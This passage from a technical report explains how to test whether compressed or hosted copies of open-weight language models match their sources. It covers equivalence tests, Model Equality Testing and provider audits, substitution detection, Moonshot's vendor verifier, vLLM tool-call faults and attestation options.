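Here $d = 0.02$ and $c = 0.10$, so the interval runs from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 5.7. A user who can accept a loss of at most 2 points can't approve the copy on this evidence.

An equivalence test requires the whole interval to lie within a tolerance set in advance, such as 2 points either way. Statisticians call this TOST, short for "two one-sided tests". A user who cares only about losses can check just the upper end of the interval. In the example with 15 lost and 5 gained refusals, the interval runs from 1.4 to 8.6 points. That copy would pass with a tolerance of 10 points, even though its p-value is significant.

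Singh calculates how many prompts such a test needs. If the two models really are equally accurate, the number that gives an 80% chance of ruling out a loss larger than the tolerance $m$ is

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,c}{m^2} \approx \frac{6.18\,c}{m^2}.$$

With $c = 0.10$ and a tolerance of 2 points, the user needs 1,546 prompts, far more than the 200 in the example. A tolerance of 5 points requires only 248. If the copy is slightly worse than the source, the test needs more prompts.

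Singh gives the same 80% for the full equivalence test, but the chance that both ends of the interval lie within the tolerance is only about 60%. Raising it to 80% requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula, which increases the number of prompts by about 39%, from 1,546 to 2,142.

Singh used published results for compressed models to estimate $c$ for several benchmarks. The table gives the results of the formula above for each benchmark's median $c$, with a tolerance of 2 points.

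| Benchmark | Results that typically change | Questions needed to rule out a larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 4.8% | 749 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 |
| All benchmarks together | 12.0% | 1,855 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many questions, because fewer of its results change. Halving the tolerance from 2 points to 1 has a larger effect, multiplying every number in the last column by four.

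Many published evaluations are too small to show whether a compressed copy performs as well as its source. Singh examined 309 comparisons, each on one task, between Llama 3.1 models and compressed copies from Red Hat and its Neural Magic team. Equivalence within 2 points was established in 53 comparisons, and a significant difference in 19. Three comparisons are in both groups, because a difference can be real but smaller than 2 points. The other 240, or 78%, established neither equivalence nor a difference.

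A copy can pass an equivalence test and still change many answers. On all 31,275 public questions in Blagojevich and Sunderland's study, Clef's Q4_K_M copy was 0.02 percentage points less accurate than the source, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to +0.16. It would pass an equivalence test with a tolerance of half a point, yet it changed 1,000 answers, 436 of them from right to wrong. A user who needs the same decisions as before should set a separate limit on the share of changed answers.

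### Example: no failures in 300 prompts

Some failures are serious enough that the user wants to limit how often they happen, whatever the source does. Examples are replies that never end or requests to other software in an invalid format. If the copy fails on a share $r$ of prompts, the probability of seeing no failure in 300 independent prompts is $(1-r)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.010.$$

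If the user sees no failures in 300 prompts, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Khan and Tiwari give the same figure for changed decisions and recommend fresh prompts for such a check. A single failure in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and represent the copy's future use. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions provide much less evidence than 300 different questions. A limit of 1% may be too high for a busy service, since it allows 100 failures a day at 10,000 daily requests.

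### Using disagreement to flag doubtful answers

The test doesn't show which future answers will be wrong. Compression mostly changes answers that the source was unsure about. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's study, Clef-flash gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the full set of questions, and those questions accounted for at least 86% of the changed answers in every compressed copy. A user could therefore run two copies at different precisions and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

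*One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) tested this idea on two small Qwen3 models with 8,398 multiple-choice questions. An 8-bit copy answered each question, and a copy with fewer bits then processed the same question. The warning score was the total probability that the second copy gave to all options except the 8-bit copy's answer. The paper compared this score with the entropy of the 8-bit copy's probabilities, which is high when several options have similar probabilities, and with a second run of the 8-bit copy with the options in a different order.

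For half the questions, the table shows how often each score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Warning score | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit copy | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Disagreement with a 6-bit copy | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Disagreement after reordering the options | 0.732 | 0.809 |

Running a second, 6-bit copy worked about as well as using the entropy, which takes no extra run. Reordering the options worked better, but it means reading the 8-bit weights again, which transfers about a third more data than running the 6-bit copy. When the smaller model answers only the half of the questions it is most certain about, its accuracy rises from 49.6% to 62.3% if certainty is measured by entropy, 63.0% with the 6-bit copy and 66.2% with reordering.

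Rounding the second copy more coarsely made disagreement a less reliable sign of wrong answers. At three bits, the smaller model's answers were close to random, so they disagreed most with the 8-bit copy's confident answers, and one measure of disagreement became higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Adding random noise to the weights instead of rounding them gave a warning that was about as useful, so the effect doesn't seem specific to quantization.

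Khan and T simulated the rounding instead of using GGUF files. They tested only multiple-choice questions, so the method may work differently for free text or refusals. Errors that both copies make with confidence also trigger no warning.

### Who tests compressed releases

Some developers test the compressed versions they release, as K2-Horizon's developer and Moonshot did, but their results don't cover copies that volunteers make.

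A published claim that a copy is as good as its source may also be hard to check. Singh audited 16 such claims from research papers, official model pages and the documentation of companies that make software for running models. None stated a tolerance in advance or released per-question results for the tasks behind the claim. Ten gave no number with the claim, only words such as "negligible". Singh could assess 11 of the claims against a tolerance of 2 points, and only one of those rested on fewer questions than the formula above requires. Missing information was therefore a more common problem than a small test. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and 16 sources are too few to represent all publishers.

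Anyone who deploys a copy therefore has to test it on the intended task, with the prompts and settings its users will have. Publishers could make this easier by releasing the source's answer to every test question, along with the exact settings used. A user without enough memory to run the source could then make a paired comparison by running only the copy, although differences in hardware and software would add some noise.

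## Checking a model served by someone else

Many people use an open-weight model through a hosting company, which runs it on its own servers and sends back only the replies. These customers have no file to hash or rebuild, so they can't see whether the company is running the developer's weights, a compressed copy or another model. They can only compare its replies with those of a trusted reference, usually the developer's weights running on hardware they control. Two servers running the same weights can answer the same prompt differently, because of run-to-run variation and because most services pick tokens partly at random, so one different reply is only weak evidence that the weights differ.

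### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checks a served model by statistically comparing two samples of replies. The user runs a set of prompts several times on both the service and the reference weights, then checks whether replies from the same source resemble each other more than replies from different sources do.

This requires a string kernel, a function that scores how similar two texts are. Gao and colleagues use one related to the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two texts differ. Their kernel instead counts the positions where two replies have the same token. If $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average score for pairs of reference replies, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ for pairs of replies from the service and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ for mixed pairs, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

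$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}.$$

Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "the red car" and "the red bus", and the service answers with "a red car" and "a blue car". The reference's two replies have two matching words, and so do the service's. The four pairs that combine a reply from each source have 2, 1, 1 and 0 matching words, an average of 1, so the MMD is $2 + 2 - 2 \times 1 = 2$. If both sources had the same distribution of replies, the MMD would be close to zero on average.

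To check whether chance could produce such a value, the user can run a permutation test. The user pools the replies, divides them at random into two new groups and recalculates the MMD, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of these random divisions with an MMD at least as high as the original. The four replies in the example can be split into two pairs in only three ways, and the two splits other than the original both give −1. The p-value is therefore 1/3, and no set of four replies could give a lower one.

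Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and took an average of 10 replies per prompt from each source. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against a range of changes that included quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). In most of these experiments they estimated p-values by drawing extra samples from the reference weights, but permutation gave similar results.

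The median conceals large differences between models:

| Model | 4-bit copy detected | 8-bit copy detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

If a service replaced Gemma 2 9B with an 8-bit copy, the test would flag the copy no more often than the original. Services also often return plain text, which makes detection harder because the user has to compare characters instead of tokens. For Llama 3 8B, comparing characters lowered the test's power to detect a 4-bit copy from 93% to 38%. Taking 50 replies per prompt instead of 10 raised the power to nearly 100%.

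### The 2024 audit of Llama services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models from one of nine companies. Each test cost less than a dollar. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights.

They flagged 11 of the 31: all four endpoints from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two of Groq's four and one of Fireworks' four. Some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

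All four of Together AI's endpoints passed. The company was one of only two providers that disclosed a change affecting the replies, and its change was quantization, so a pass doesn't prove that a company runs the original weights. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

These results describe services as they were in 2024, and providers can change their software at any time. A user can detect such changes by using the same test to compare a service's current replies with ones saved earlier. This doesn't require reference weights, so it also works for models too large for the user to run.

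### What else can change the replies

A significant result means that the replies differ, but quantization is only one possible reason. Another is a different temperature. The program divides the logits by this number before turning them into probabilities, so a lower temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely. When Gao and colleagues ran unaltered weights at a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1, the test detected the difference in at least 97% of cases. The test also detects fine-tuning, and a different chat template changes the replies too.

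The flagged replies from Perplexity were less varied than the reference's. A lower temperature could explain this, but the text alone isn't enough to establish the cause.

A difference doesn't always mean worse answers. On a small set of programming tasks, the flagged Llama 3.1 8B from Fireworks solved 68%, and Meta's weights at 32 bits solved 67%. Groq's version, also flagged, solved 26%. These scores are a rough guide at best, because Meta's own weights solved only 39% at 16 bits.

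Later comparisons have found similar gaps between hosts. In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at different providers, and Willison (2025) called the differences surprising in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. Durner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Amazon Bedrock scored 6.3 points below the best provider on difficult science questions and about 10% below on the AIME mathematics competition. Durner notes that higher scores appeared later, which suggests at least some of the gap came from faults providers could fix.

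Unofficial resellers may be a greater risk. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, cites an audit of 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 papers. Nearly 46% of the endpoints the audit tested failed a check of which model was answering.

Text-based tests can also lead to false accusations against honest companies. Many hosts put their own system prompt in front of the user's request, which changes the wording of the replies but not the model. *AgentProv* (2026) reports false accusations for this reason and proposes comparing which tools a model calls, because added prompts affect tool choice much less.

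### Quantized copies and occasional substitution

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines several ways a company can make a substitution harder to detect. The company can serve a quantized copy, which writes much like its source. Classifiers trained to tell the two apart by their text did no better than guessing. It can also use the cheaper model for only some requests, so that most of the responses a tester collects are genuine. If it recognizes the prompts of a well-known benchmark, it can answer those with the real model and everything else with the substitute.

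Looking for exact matches between replies doesn't work either. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to various services with greedy decoding, and none of the replies fully matched those from their own copies of the models. They concluded that no software method then available could reliably catch a determined provider in all cases.

More recent work confirms that occasional substitution is hard to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, collected replies from 26 apparently honest endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Such endpoints can differ in temperature, default system prompts and penalties for repeated words, often without documentation. A test therefore needs a higher threshold to avoid flagging honest endpoints over these differences. With that threshold, an adapted version of Model Equality Testing detected none of the simulated services that answered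 10% of 200 requests with another model.

*API-TAIL* proposes scoring each reply separately with the reference weights. At each position $t$, it takes the surprisal $s_t$, which is the negative logarithm of the token's probability. It subtracts the surprisal that the model would expect on average, $H_t$, and adds up the differences. With $\sigma_t^2$ as the variance of the surprisal, the score for a reply is

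$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

A host's settings tend to shift the scores of all its replies together. The method therefore finds the single temperature that brings the batch's average score closest to zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a batch of 200 from an honest host would contain about 0.3 such replies. The actual threshold comes from running the reference model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

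With 200 requests and 10% of the replies replaced, this method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and falsely flagged an endpoint that had substituted nothing at most 6.9% of the time. When Qwen3.6-27B replaced Qwen3.8-27B in ordinary user requests, the method caught it 69% of the time if the older model came from an outside provider, but never if it came from the developer's own platform.

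None of this helps a user who suspects quantization. *API-TAIL* counts 8-bit services as honest, sets 4-bit ones aside, and looks only for a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests for quantization directly, with a 4-bit copy of a small Qwen3 model in place of the 16-bit one. Suppose the copy answers a share $\epsilon$ of requests, and each of its replies has a probability $q$ of giving it away. Leaving false alarms aside, the number of requests needed to catch it with probability $1-\delta$ is about

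$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon q}.$$

For a 95% chance with $q = 0.1$, the user needs 30 requests if the copy answers every one and 300 if it answers a tenth of them. But the preprint found no general rule for $q$, which depended on the model and the prompts.

### Moonshot's tests for hosting companies

A developer can make checking easier by publishing reference results for its own model. Moonshot AI began doing this in 2025, after users of its Kimi K2 models got different results from different hosts. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* focuses on tool calling and compares each host with Moonshot's own service. It measures how closely the host's model matches Moonshot's in when it calls a tool, and what share of its calls have the required format. EvalScope's *k2 verifier* documentation gives a similarity of 0.73 as the rough pass mark for the first measure.

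A host can format every call correctly and still behave differently from the original service. In the 15 November 2025 results for Kimi K2 Thinking, all calls from both Moonshot and the host Fireworks had the right format, but Fireworks made 1,703 calls, 13% fewer than Moonshot's 1,958.

Moonshot expanded the project when it released Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks for what it now calls the Kimi Vendor Verifier:

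| Check | Faults it is meant to reveal | Score of Moonshot's own service |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter check | Host doesn't enforce the required settings | Host must pass before the other checks |
| OCRBench | Errors in handling images | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | KV-cache faults and quantization damage in long answers | 98.4 |
| Tool calls | Calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format | Published separately |
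| SWE-Bench | Errors in long programming tasks | None listed |

The parameter check comes first because wrong settings explained a significant share of the low scores users had reported. In thinking mode, Moonshot's service now requires a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. The AIME test allows answers of up to 98,304 tokens and averages 32 runs, so it can reveal damage that short answers would not. No check measures refusals, which can change when the KV cache is compressed, even if the weights stay the same.

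The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, too much for most individual users. Moonshot has released the code for every check except SWE-Bench and promises a public leaderboard of hosts. Its announcement lists scores only for its own service.

Moonshot also sells access to the model, so it competes with the companies it tests. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* says that the company's official service gives a major boost to tool calling, and links to that service. Anyone can rerun the published checks, which makes biased scores easier to expose, but Moonshot still chose the tests and uses its own service as the standard.

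A low score wouldn't show that a host had quantized the model further. A host that serves Kimi K2.6 in four bits may have changed nothing, since Moonshot released the model in INT4.

### How vLLM lost most of its tool calls

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces a very low score to causes other than quantization. A developer ran Kimi K2 in the server program vLLM and tested it with about 4,000 requests from Moonshot's verifier. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. The model in vLLM attempted 248, of which 218 were valid.

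Three faults in how vLLM and the model's files worked together were responsible:

- **A missing start marker.** The chat template needed an instruction to add the marker that opens the model's turn. vLLM passes on only options that the template code lists by name, for security reasons, and this one was not on the list. The prompt ended after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.
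- **An empty message.** vLLM turned empty messages in the conversation history into a list with one empty item. The template expected text, so it copied the list's brackets and labels into the prompt.
- **A strict parser.** Kimi's format for naming a call to a search tool is "functions.search:2". The model sometimes wrote "search:2", often because the history contained names in another style, and vLLM then discarded the whole call.

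The developer found the first fault by building the prompt separately and sending it to vLLM as finished text, which made most of the failures disappear. Moonshot then corrected the template and the tokenizer settings. In the final test, the model made 1,325 calls, of which 1,007 were valid according to the results table and 971 according to the text. Users who had downloaded the model before the correction would still have had the old template, a problem similar to having a GGUF file with no template.

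About a quarter of the calls remained invalid. In some, the model called a tool that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would name an unavailable tool. The service also rewrites the names of earlier calls into Kimi's format before the model sees them. vLLM did neither at the time. A host could therefore run the exact weights Moonshot released and still score lower, because part of the reference score comes from software that Moonshot had not released with the model.

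### What the hosting company could provide

A company that wants its customers to be able to check can give them more than text. The options differ in what they can establish and in how much work they require:

| Evidence | What the company has to do | What the customer can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Return them with each reply | Whether they match those of the reference weights | Whether other requests get the same model |
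| Signed replies | Sign each request and reply, and publish its key | Who sent the reply and whether anyone changed it on the way | Which weights produced it |
| Trusted hardware | Run the model on suitable chips and let others verify the software and weights | Which program and weights ran | Whether the chip is secure and the program correct |

Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. They can reveal a change that doesn't show in the text. If the source gives a token a probability of 0.90 and a compressed copy gives it 0.86, both will usually write the same word, but the logarithms are −0.105 and −0.151. Cai and colleagues consider comparing log-probabilities the strongest of the software methods. For this comparison, the customer needs the reference weights and has to allow for small differences between GPUs and programs.

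Providers differ in how many log-probabilities they return. In March 2025, DeepSeek returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, Hugging Face for the top five, Together AI for one and Amazon Bedrock for none. A dishonest provider could withhold log-probabilities, or use the genuine model whenever it suspected a test.

Signed replies address a different problem, the chain of resellers that may stand between the customer and the company running the model. In the system that Guan proposes, the customer's program asks for a signature as part of its request. The company hashes the request and the reply, signs the two hashes together and attaches the signature. If the reply arrives in pieces, each piece changes a running hash,

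$$c_i = H(c_{i-1}, h_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the hash of piece $i$ and its position. Removing, adding or reordering a piece changes the final value. Intermediaries that legitimately alter a request, for example by adding a system prompt, can sign a record of the change.

A reseller couldn't pass off another model's reply as one Moonshot had signed, but Moonshot could sign a reply from any model. Guan says the signature doesn't prove which weights ran or rule out a hidden prompt. The proposal is a single-author preprint with a prototype tested on local machines. Companies would have to add it to their services before customers could use it.

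Trusted hardware could provide the missing evidence of which weights a provider is running. The protected area of a chip, which Liu and Tsai suggest using for quantization, can also run a model and sign a statement of which software and weights it loaded. NVIDIA offers this on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with Llama 3 8B on one H100 GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, the server produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second, and the first token took 79 milliseconds instead of 68. With a single request, throughput fell by 15.4%.

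The company needs the right GPUs and must offer the signed statements to customers. Outsiders must also be able to inspect the server software and find out which weights match the hash in the statement. Cryptographic proofs could in principle provide the same check without trust in a chip maker, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

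If the statement gave the hash of a published compressed file, customers could download that file and test it themselves. The statement would also have to cover the chat template and default settings, since the template alone caused Kimi K2 to lose most of its tool calls in vLLM.
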